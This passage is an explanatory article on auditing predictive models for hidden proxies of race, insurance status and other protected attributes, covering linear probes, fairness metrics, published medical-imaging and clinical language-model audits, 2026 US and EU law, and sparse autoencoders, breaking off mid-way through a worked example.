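# Finding proxies for race, insurance status and other protected attributes inside predictive models with sparse autoencoders

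## How a model can use an attribute it was never given

Hospitals, lenders and employers use predictive models to score people from their records, for example on the probability that they have a disease or will miss a loan payment. Developers often leave race, sex and similar characteristics out of the data to keep them from affecting the score, but the score can still depend on them because other data carry the same information. Auditors therefore look inside the model for proxies for these characteristics. One recent tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal numbers into features that a person can inspect one at a time.

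A protected attribute is a characteristic that, under law or policy, should not drive a decision. The list in the California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024) includes race, religious creed, national origin, disability, marital status, sex, gender identity, age, sexual orientation and veteran status. Health insurance is not on the list, but in the United States insurance type follows income closely enough that researchers also treat it as sensitive. Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes, Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and most others have private insurance.

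A proxy is an input, or a pattern across several inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. In 2025, California added a definition of the word to its employment rules, covering any characteristic or category that correlates closely with a protected one, according to DCI Consulting's *CA FEHA Amendments Cheat Sheet* (2026).

In lending, the average default rate at an applicant's college can act as a proxy. The student lender Earnest used that rate in its underwriting model, and Massachusetts alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and drop the variable, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). In hiring, a puzzle game can reveal a disability, and the California Civil Rights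 Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) warns that such a game may amount to an unlawful medical inquiry. In medicine, routine blood oxygen readings carry some information about race, because pulse oximeters, which work by shining light through a finger, are sensitive to skin colour.

### Why deleting the column fails

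Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 70% of group A and 20% of group B have Medicaid. Guessing "A" for everyone with Medicaid and "B" for everyone else would be right for 70% of group A and 80% of group B, or 75% overall, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With two more inputs of the same strength, independent of each other and of insurance within each group, going with the majority of the three would be right 84% of the time.

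The information can affect a model's scores even if the model doesn't make this guess explicitly. Suppose doctors used to order a follow-up scan for 40% of group A and 60% of group B, for reasons unconnected with health or insurance, and a developer trains a model on those records after deleting race. The scan rate is about 44% among people with Medicaid, because seven in nine of them belong to group A, and about 55% among everyone else. A model that learns these two rates gives group A an average score of 47.5% and group B 52.5%, so deleting race has cut the gap from 20 points to 5. If the model uses all three inputs, the gap rises to about 10 points.

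Accuracy depends on the cut-off and the sizes of the groups, so most studies instead report the AUC (also written AUROC). This is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, if we draw one person at random from each group, only the person from group A has Medicaid in 56% of draws, and the two tie in another 38%. The AUC is therefore 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

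In real medical data, models can reach about the same level with inputs that seem much less related to race than insurance does. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation with an AUC of 0.74. Pulse oximetry contributed most. With only oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, the AUC was 0.72, but it fell to 0.60 when oxygen values from an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings. Much of the racial information therefore seems to come from the oximeter. Some of it lies in combinations of inputs, because logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, reached an AUC of just 0.61 on the full set of vital signs.

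### Reading an attribute from inside a model

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The list of numbers a layer computes for an input is its activation. In DenseNet-121, a standard image network, the second-to-last layer produces 1,024 numbers per image. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how the final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce, for instance, a probability of fluid around the lungs. The numbers are not labelled with meanings, so an auditor cannot look up the one for race.

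Each image can be treated as a point in a space with 1,024 axes. If the points for women tend to lie further along some line than the points for men, that line is a direction for recorded sex. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to find such a line. The researcher freezes the model, collects activations for people whose attribute is on record, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* separates the groups, where *h* is the activation. The probe's AUC on new cases measures how well the probe can read the attribute from the activations. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a probe on a frozen chest X-ray model recovered more demographic information than three experienced radiologists could read from the same images.

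### Encoding and reliance

A successful probe shows that the model encodes the attribute, meaning that its activations contain information about it. Reliance is a stronger claim because it also requires that this information changes the model's output.

A layer can encode race perfectly even when the diagnosis does not rely on it. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*. The disease score is *h₁ + h₂*, and *h₁ − h₂* is positive for every patient in one racial group and negative for every patient in the other. A race probe would put patients with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) in different groups, but both have a disease score of 4. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes. They conclude that a positive probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence of reliance, because probing also detects the attribute in an unknown number of models that don't use it.

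It is fairly safe to assume that a probe at the second-to-last layer will detect any attribute the model uses, because the model only takes a weighted sum of that layer's activations, and a probe could copy the weights. The assumption is less safe at earlier layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the patches that contained the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count. A failed probe at an inner layer therefore doesn't show that the model isn't using the attribute.

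Showing that a model relies on an attribute requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations or behaviour change as expected. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) read sex from activations with an AUC of 0.94, but subtracting it hardly affected the predicted findings.

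### Race in medical images

Much of the concern about hidden attributes in medical AI goes back to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), first released as the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally regard as impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

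The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. The team also couldn't trace the signal to any one part of the image. In most cases a single ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole, and some signal remained even when they shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels.

All of those experiments trained models to predict race, so they tested whether the images contain information about it. Another experiment in the preprint tested whether a disease model encodes race. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze it and fitted a new final layer to predict race, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The network had therefore encoded race without being trained to. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* later reported that disease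 models for eye and skin images also encode age, race and sex. The pattern does not hold for every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, race prediction from heart ultrasound was weaker, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders.

Disease training may also contribute little to how strongly a model encodes race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Glocker and colleagues compared disease models with a network trained on everyday photographs and found that the two encoded race to a similar degree. The photograph network could not have learned that race predicts a diagnosis, so its encoding must come from general-purpose image processing that happens to preserve the racial signal.

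Sutariya and Petersen tested whether preprocessing the images would weaken that signal. They trained disease models on X-rays from one hospital after masking (blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them), cropping to a box around the lungs, or evening out local contrast. For new patients from the same hospital, race remained readable at an AUC of 0.63 to 0.64 with or without preprocessing. On images from a second hospital, the AUC for race was 0.623 without preprocessing. Cropping lowered it to 0.593 and left diagnostic performance nearly intact (0.738, against 0.742). Masking lowered it further, to 0.566, but diagnostic performance fell to 0.696.

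The paper calls cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, in which a model relies on race because it happens to predict the label in the training data. The evidence is thin. Cropping helped at only one of two hospitals, and there it reduced how strongly the model encoded race, which is different from reducing its reliance on race. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital and widened slightly at the first.

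### Insurance type in normal chest X-rays

A model that seems to predict insurance status from an X-ray may be detecting age instead. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.70 for insurance, but the network focused on bone edges and joints, which suggests it was detecting age. Age and insurance type are closely linked. In the data used for *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), patients aged 60 and over accounted for 81% of the X-rays from people with Medicare, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance.

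In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using only frontal images of patients under 65, with the label "no finding" and no medical devices in view. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and 6,261 from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. They grouped Medicaid and Medicare patients as "public" and trained three networks to distinguish them from privately insured patients. The networks were DenseNet-121, which is built from small local filters; SwinV2, a vision transformer; and MedMamba, which combines local filters with a component that processes the image as a sequence. Chen and colleagues presented the final version of the paper at the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning in July 2026.

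| AUC for public versus private insurance | DenseNet-121 | SwinV2 | MedMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR-JPG | 0.701 | 0.618 | 0.668 |
| MIMIC-CXR-JPG, random labels | 0.506 | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| MIMIC-CXR-JPG, trained on White patients only | 0.695 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| CheXpert | 0.683 | 0.606 | 0.618 |
| CheXpert, trained on White patients only | 0.654 | 0.585 | 0.581 |

The figures of 0.70 and 0.68 come from the best of the three networks. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one publicly and one privately insured patient, the network ranks them correctly seven times in ten. That is too weak to establish any one patient's insurance status, but well above the result for the control with random labels.

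The networks might have been reading age, race and sex from the images and inferring insurance from those. Race was a plausible clue, since 44% of the White patients in the Boston training images had private insurance, compared with 27% of the Black patients. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the three attributes, without any image, to five standard classifiers, and the best of these reached 0.59. They also retrained the networks on White patients alone. Performance barely changed in the Boston data. It dropped in the Stanford data, though only about 2,500 training images remained there.

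The check on race is more convincing than the check on age. The study grouped ages into three broad bands (1–39, 40–49 and 50–64), but a network can estimate age from an X-ray much more finely, so the 0.59 may understate what age contributes. The public insurance group is also not purely low-income, because people under 65 mostly qualify for Medicare through long-term disability. Disability could leave its own traces in chest X-rays that radiologists report as normal.

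To locate the signal, Chen and colleagues divided each image into a 3 × 3 grid and retrained MedMamba on images with parts blacked out. Removing any one cell left the AUC between 0.651 and 0.667, against 0.668 for the full image. Keeping only one cell still gave 0.592 to 0.638, with the higher values in the upper two-thirds of the chest. The signal is spread across the image, as it was for race, so a developer could not remove it by cropping out a tag or corner. Its cause is not known, but Chen and colleagues lean towards the long-term bodily effects of stress, nutrition and access to care, partly because the result was strongest in data from a single hospital. They accept that positioning, exposure and equipment are also plausible. Using data from one hospital does not rule those out, because a hospital may have several machines and use them for different patients.

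The study shows that insurance type can be predicted from normal chest X-rays, but every network in it was trained to predict insurance, so it does not show that any disease model uses that information. Testing this would require taking a model trained on disease, finding insurance encoded in its activations, and then showing that its diagnoses change when that information changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show insurance biasing disease prediction, and describe such bias as a reasonable assumption.

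### A heart classifier without demographic inputs

In *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025) trained classifiers to detect severe left ventricular hypertrophy, a marked thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, from a chest X-ray alone. An earlier system had explicitly used age and sex. The training set had 11,190 images, half of them from patients with the condition. The vision transformer reached an AUC of 0.82, and the ResNet-18, an older type of image network, reached 0.76.

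They then measured encoding with mutual information, which captures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about an attribute and, unlike a linear probe, is not limited to straight-line relationships. The method trains a small network *T* to give high scores to true pairs of activation *F* and attribute *A*, and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. The scores give a lower bound on the mutual information:

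*I(F; A) ≥ E*<sub>true pairs</sub>*[T] − log E*<sub>shuffled pairs</sub>*[e<sup>T</sup>]*

Both classifiers encoded age most strongly and sex second, ahead of the thickness of the heart's walls, which defines the disease. The order of age and sex means little, because mutual information with a two-valued attribute such as sex cannot exceed one bit, while age has no such limit. The transformer is weaker evidence because Pal and colleagues froze its main body, which had learned from X-rays by filling in hidden parts of the image, and trained only the final layers on the heart condition. Whatever the main body encodes about age was there before that training. They trained the ResNet end to end on the diagnosis, and its encoding of age and sex rose sharply in the last representation before the output.

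Pal and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the diagnosis would change, so they did not test whether the model relies on this information. A change would still need interpretation, because cardiologists also use different thresholds for this condition depending on a patient's age and sex.

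## Choosing a fairness standard and measuring it from outside the model

A model is sometimes right to use a protected attribute. A heart classifier that uses sex to apply the right threshold does what a cardiologist would do. But few people would defend a classifier that gave patients on Medicaid lower scores than privately insured patients with equally thick heart walls. Before measuring anything, an auditor therefore has to decide which attributes are allowed to affect the output and for what reason. Fairness standards make that decision precise enough to test.

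### Four standards

The protected attribute *A* has groups *a* and *b*. The true outcome *Y* is 1 if a patient has the disease, and the decision *Ŷ* is 1 if the model flags the patient.

Demographic parity holds if the model flags the same share of each group, whatever their true outcomes:

*P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)*

Equal error rates, also known as equalised odds, hold if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a flag in each group:

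*P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)*, for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

When *y* = 1, this probability is the sensitivity, the share of sick people the model flags. When *y* = 0, it is the false-positive rate, the share of healthy people the model flags.

Equal predictive value holds if flagged people are equally likely to have the disease in each group:

*P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)*

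Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. It holds if the model would have made the same decision about a person who had belonged to the other group all along:

*P(Ŷ*<sub>a</sub> *= 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ*<sub>b</sub> *= 1 | X = x, A = a)*

Here *x* is the person's actual inputs, and *Ŷ*<sub>b</sub> is the decision the model would have made if the person had been in group *b*. Estimating *Ŷ*<sub>b</sub> requires a causal model of everything that group membership affects. If membership affects the kind of insurance people have, the person may have had different insurance in group *b*, so a model that never received *A* as an input can still fail the test.

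### Why the standards conflict

Suppose a screening model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Sick people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
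| Share of flagged people with the disease | 67% | 47% |

The model has equal error rates in both groups, but the difference in prevalence is enough to make it violate both demographic parity and equal predictive value. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the model flags a share *sp + f(1 − p)* of a group. The gap in flag rates between the groups is *(s − f)(p*<sub>A</sub> *− p*<sub>B</sub>*)*, or 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percentage points. This gap disappears only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model flags sick and healthy people at the same rate, which would make the model useless. The odds that a flag is correct are *(s/f) × p/(1 − p)*, or 2 to 1 in group A and 8 to 9 in group B.

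A developer can meet one of the other standards by changing the threshold for group B, but doing so increases one type of error. Flagging 24% of group B would mean flagging 70 more people. The model has already found most of the sick people, so perhaps 5 of the 70 would be sick and 65 healthy. To raise the predictive value to 67%, the developer could make the threshold stricter until the model flagged, say, 60 sick and 30 healthy people. It would then miss 40 sick people in group B instead of 20.

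The appropriate fairness standard depends partly on whether the recorded outcome can be trusted. In disease screening with a reliable diagnosis, equal error rates are appealing because they give sick people the same chance of detection in every group. A doctor deciding what to do about a flag may care more about predictive value. But both standards depend on the label being correct. If doctors order scans unequally for reasons unrelated to health, a model that predicts those orders perfectly makes no errors in either group but reproduces the whole gap, which a test for demographic parity would detect.

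### Measuring gaps between groups

To compute a group metric, an auditor keeps the model and its threshold fixed and runs it on people whose attribute and true outcome are on record. Within each group, the auditor counts how many sick people and how many healthy people the model flags, and how many of each it doesn't. These four counts give the flag rate, sensitivity, false-positive rate and predictive value, and the gap is the difference between two groups' rates. With the model's scores, the auditor can also compute an AUC for each group, or check whether scores vary with age among people who share a diagnosis.

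Some gap between groups will appear even if the model performs equally well for everyone, because each rate comes from a limited number of people. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* estimated how large a gap chance alone could produce by drawing patients at random, with replacement, 1,000 times, keeping all of a patient's images together. Subtracting each group's actual rate from its rate in the draw left only the sampling noise, and an observed gap counted as significant if this noise produced an equally large gap in few of the draws. The study also shuffled race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in false-positive rates 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%, the rate the test should have.

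The study used 702,206 images and 133 disease classifiers, 117 of them for chest X-rays. Each classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of a frozen image encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into numbers. Each classifier used the same threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in validation data.

| Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray classifiers | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
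|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant AUC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Median AUC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUC gap needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Classifiers with a significant gap in false-positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false-positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

Within each hospital, the classifiers ranked patients about equally well in every racial group, but their errors at the shared threshold differed between groups. Gaps between men and women followed a similar pattern. Pooling the hospitals would have obscured the similarity in ranking, since 40 of the 117 classifiers showed a significant racial gap in AUC on the pooled data. Part of that gap came from differences between hospitals, because the racial groups were distributed differently across them.

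One would expect this pattern if one group's scores were all a little higher or lower than another's. Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the order within the group, and therefore its AUC, unchanged, but pushes more people over the threshold. Sensitivity and false positives should then rise together, and they mostly did. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median classifier wrongly flagged 28% of X-rays without the finding for White patients and 13% for Hispanic patients. It also detected 70% of the real findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic patients.

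Changing the encoder made little difference. The median racial gap in false-positive rates within hospitals was about 9 points for public encoders, 10 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and 9 for an untrained encoder with random weights. The study therefore suggests that developers examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model, although it didn't test any method for adjusting thresholds. It found no significant AUC gaps, but its test would usually have missed a gap of 0.05.

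Age probably explains much of the difference in classifier performance between insurance groups. Within hospitals, 116 of the 117 classifiers had significantly different false-positive rates for patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance, and 59 had significantly different AUCs. Among patients in the same age band, only 18 classifiers had a significant gap in false-positive rates and none had a significant gap in AUC. But the age-matched groups were also smaller, and the median gap fell from 8.9 to 6.3 points while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4, so this comparison could have missed a modest effect of insurance.

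### Looking for the source of a gap in the data

A gap can also come from too little data on one group, or from a label that means different things in different groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for telling these causes apart with a small sample of the data. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on increasingly large samples from each group. It uses how the reconstruction error changes with sample size to estimate the number of examples a model would need to learn that group, and reports the base-2 logarithm of that number. The method recommends collecting balanced data if the groups together are easier to learn than either alone, and otherwise collecting more data from the group that is harder to learn.

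The method can also compare labels. A well-known care-management algorithm used healthcare costs to decide who needed extra help. It predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but cost was a biased measure of need. Black patients had historically received less care, so they could need more help than White patients with the same predicted costs. Among patients classed as high-risk by total costs, the AEquity scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47, equivalent to needing about 1.4 times as many examples for one group. The difference was no longer significant when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

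For chest X-rays, the study compared Black patients on Medicaid with White patients before and after AEquity guided the collection of training data. It reports that the gap between the groups shrank by 94.6% for precision (predictive value), 68.7% for false-positive rate, 33.3% for false-negative rate and 14.4% for true-positive rate (sensitivity).

These figures don't fit together well. The false-negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity, so the two gaps must be the same size and should shrink by the same percentage. The study also reports an absolute reduction of 18.8 points for false negatives, which would imply an original gap of 56 points if the gap shrank by 33.3%. The 33.3% may instead describe a fall in the false-negative rate itself. The direction of the results is encouraging, but an auditor shouldn't rely on their size.

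A smaller gap may also not help anyone. In the study's comparison of Black and White patients for one network, the AUC gap for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, shrank by 29%, but the AUC fell for both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. An audit should report each group's performance as well as the difference.

### Attribute swaps and template tests

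Group metrics compare different people, who may differ in many ways besides the attribute. An attribute swap compares a person's record with an edited copy of itself. The auditor finds where the input states or signals the attribute, such as the race in a hospital note or the name on a CV, and changes only that. The model then scores both versions, and the auditor averages the difference over many records:

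*effect = average of [score(x with b) − score(x with a)]*

When records differ only in the stated attribute, a consistent difference in the output shows that the attribute affects it. The result also depends on which records are used. In hiring tests, for instance, adding realistic context about the employer can change it.

A template test does the same with sentences that have a slot for the attribute. It suits language models that fill in missing words, since the auditor can read the probability of any word directly. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, used it on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on notes from a Boston hospital.

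Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, for example one about a patient becoming agitated when staff tried to reposition them. In each sentence, Soetan hid the word of interest and inserted one of eight descriptions combining race and gender, with "White male" as the reference. For words about behaviour and cooperation, the score for word *w*, sentence *S* and description *D* was

*log P(w | S, D) − log P(w | S, White male)*

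If the model gave "agitated" a probability of 2% for a White man and 1% for a Black man, the score would be log 0.5, or about −0.69. For words about who makes decisions, such as "requested" and "agreed", Soetan compared the probabilities directly. Soetan then used paired t-tests to check whether the difference was consistent across sentences.

ClinicalBERT gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" lower probabilities for Black men and women than for White men. "Agitated" was also less likely for Black patients but more likely for Hispanic and Asian men, so harsher words weren't consistently more likely for minority patients. Soetan interprets the results for Black patients as a suppression of active agency, meaning that the model is less likely to describe them as making choices about their care.

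Soetan also asked whether the model had copied these associations from the hospital's notes. "Requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, the opposite of the model's tendency. The audit found that 21 of 32 significant results went in the opposite direction from the notes, which Soetan takes as evidence that the model mostly generated the bias itself.

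That conclusion is too strong. The audit lists only 17 significant results and corrects for 17 comparisons. Of the 16 results that can be checked against the published word frequencies, 13 do point the other way. But the frequencies count words across whole notes, while the model predicts a word in a particular sentence, so the two can differ without the model adding any bias.

Soetan reports that all 17 results survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, but the correction must have left out the non-significant tests. Some of the results have a p-value of 0.050, which can survive at the 5% level only if every test in the correction was significant. With 17 word slots and seven comparison groups, there were up to 119 tests, and about six would pass the 5% level by chance. Correcting for all 119 would leave about three results: "requested"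 for Black men and women, and "agreed" for Black women. These are reasonable evidence that the stated race affects ClinicalBERT's word predictions, but they don't show that it would affect a diagnosis or a discharge decision made with the model.

### What the law requires in late 2026

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately affects a group without a legitimate justification, and group metrics are most useful for assessing it. Evidence that a model relies on a protected attribute is closer to evidence of disparate treatment, although that may also depend on what the people who built or used the model intended.

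In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades, a lender could be liable under that test for an unjustified disparate impact. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A proxy that an audit finds inside a credit model would not meet that definition without evidence of intent.

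The rule also limits the remedies lenders can use. A statistically validated credit-scoring system may use age as a variable, provided that it doesn't count an older applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. A hospital might set a separate threshold for each racial group in an imaging model, but a lender that did this would be using race as a prohibited variable.

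The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others had already challenged it in a federal court in Washington but didn't ask the court to suspend it, and that briefing runs until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second challenge, which the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed on October 29.

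The CFPB rule does not settle the matter for every loan or state. The Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and states can have their own rules. New Jersey's rule is also being challenged in court. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders to make race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids.

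Employers can still face both kinds of claim. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and four justices accepted it for age discrimination in *Smith v. City of Jackson* in 2005, as the CFPB recounts in its rule. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order affects what federal agencies pursue, but it can't repeal a statute, so workers and applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

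Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main federal provision in health care, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Insurance status is not on the list, so a model's reliance on it would raise a Section 1557 question only through its connection with a listed attribute, such as race or disability.

The 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper flowcharts for triage, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. Hospitals and other covered organisations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination from these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025,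 a federal court in Tennessee struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI for employment and credit assessment as high-risk, but most obligations for such systems are not yet in effect. An amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation, including medical devices, they now start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

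The same amendment makes the tests easier to run. An auditor can't compare racial groups without knowing people's race, which European data-protection law treats as a special category of data that organisations generally may not process. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that providers must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, and must restrict re-use of the sensitive data, keep it secure and delete it after correcting the bias. Article 4a also extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that deploy them. The European Commission had proposed a looser condition, but lawmakers restored strict necessity, according to the law firm Cooley.

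### What output tests leave open

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* cautions that a significant gap between groups does not identify its cause or show that a model is unfair. The chest X-ray classifiers may have given White patients higher scores because the models picked up race from the image and had learned that it predicts the label, or because the groups differed in other illnesses, in how technicians took the X-rays or in how radiologists described them. All of these could produce the same false-positive rates.

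Equal results across groups don't rule out reliance on a protected attribute either. Suppose a model adds five points to the scores of younger women and subtracts five from those of older women. Its average score for women could match the average for men, even though it uses sex in every case. Splitting the results by age would reveal this, but an auditor can't check every combination of characteristics, and the groups soon become too small to measure as more characteristics are combined.

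Attribute swaps avoid the problem of comparing different people, but they change only what the auditor edits. Replacing "Black" with "White" in a hospital note leaves the patient's insurance, neighbourhood and oximeter readings unchanged. If the model infers race from those, the swap may not change the score, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that race has no effect. A swap can also make a record implausible, for example by changing a pregnant patient's sex to male, and the model's response to such a record is weak evidence of how it treats real patients.

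The scan model that received insurance type but not race is an extreme case, because it had no race input to swap. Chest X-rays are difficult for a similar reason: the racial signal is spread across the image, and nobody knows which pixels to edit. To change that signal, an auditor has to find it in the model's activations.

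## Training or choosing a dictionary for the model

A linear probe can find a direction for race in a model's activations, but training it requires patients' recorded race. The direction may also mix race with correlated variables, such as insurance or the type of scanner. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels and splits the activations into thousands of candidate features. The auditor then checks which features correlate with the attribute. This works only if the dictionary, the full set of features, represents the model well.

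### Why single neurons are hard to read

The individual numbers in an activation, which researchers call neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Glyph* (2026), which presents a tool for interpreting clinical models, reports that a single dimension of these models' activations typically mixes unrelated clinical concepts.

A likely reason is that a layer with 384 neurons can have a separate neuron for at most 384 properties, while a model of health records may have to distinguish thousands. The layer can represent more properties if each one is represented by a direction across many neurons. These directions overlap a little, which causes few problems as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. This is plausible for health records, since most patients have only a handful of all possible diagnoses.

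An SAE tries to recover these directions by writing each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them:

*x* = Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *v*<sub>i</sub> + *b* + error

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is its strength on this input (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. The error term is the part of the activation that the features don't reproduce. There are usually several times as many features as neurons, but most features have a strength of zero on any one input.

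### Training an SAE

To train an SAE, the auditor freezes the model, runs it on many inputs and collects the activations at one layer. The SAE's encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative results to zero, which gives the strengths. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction and adds everything up, including *b*, to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss. In the common form that Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the loss with an L1 penalty is

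loss = average of [ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ]

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, *λ* times the sum of the strengths, pushes most strengths to zero. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty (*λ* = 0), keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This lets the auditor choose the number of active features directly, but a simple input gets as many as a complicated one. An L1 penalty lets the number vary between inputs but makes the surviving strengths too small. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

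### One activation by hand

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an SAE has learned three features from it. The diabetes feature has direction (1, 0), kidney disease has (0, 1), and Medicaid has (0.6, 0.8). The constant *b* is (1, 1). Both neurons are more active for patients on Medicaid, so neither responds only to a disease.

One patient's activation is (4.2, 4.9). Subtracting *b* leaves (3.2, 3.9). In this simple SAE, the encoder measures how far that point lies along each direction, which gives 3.2 for diabetes, 3.9 for kidney disease and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04 for Medicaid. With *k* = 1, only Medicaid remains:

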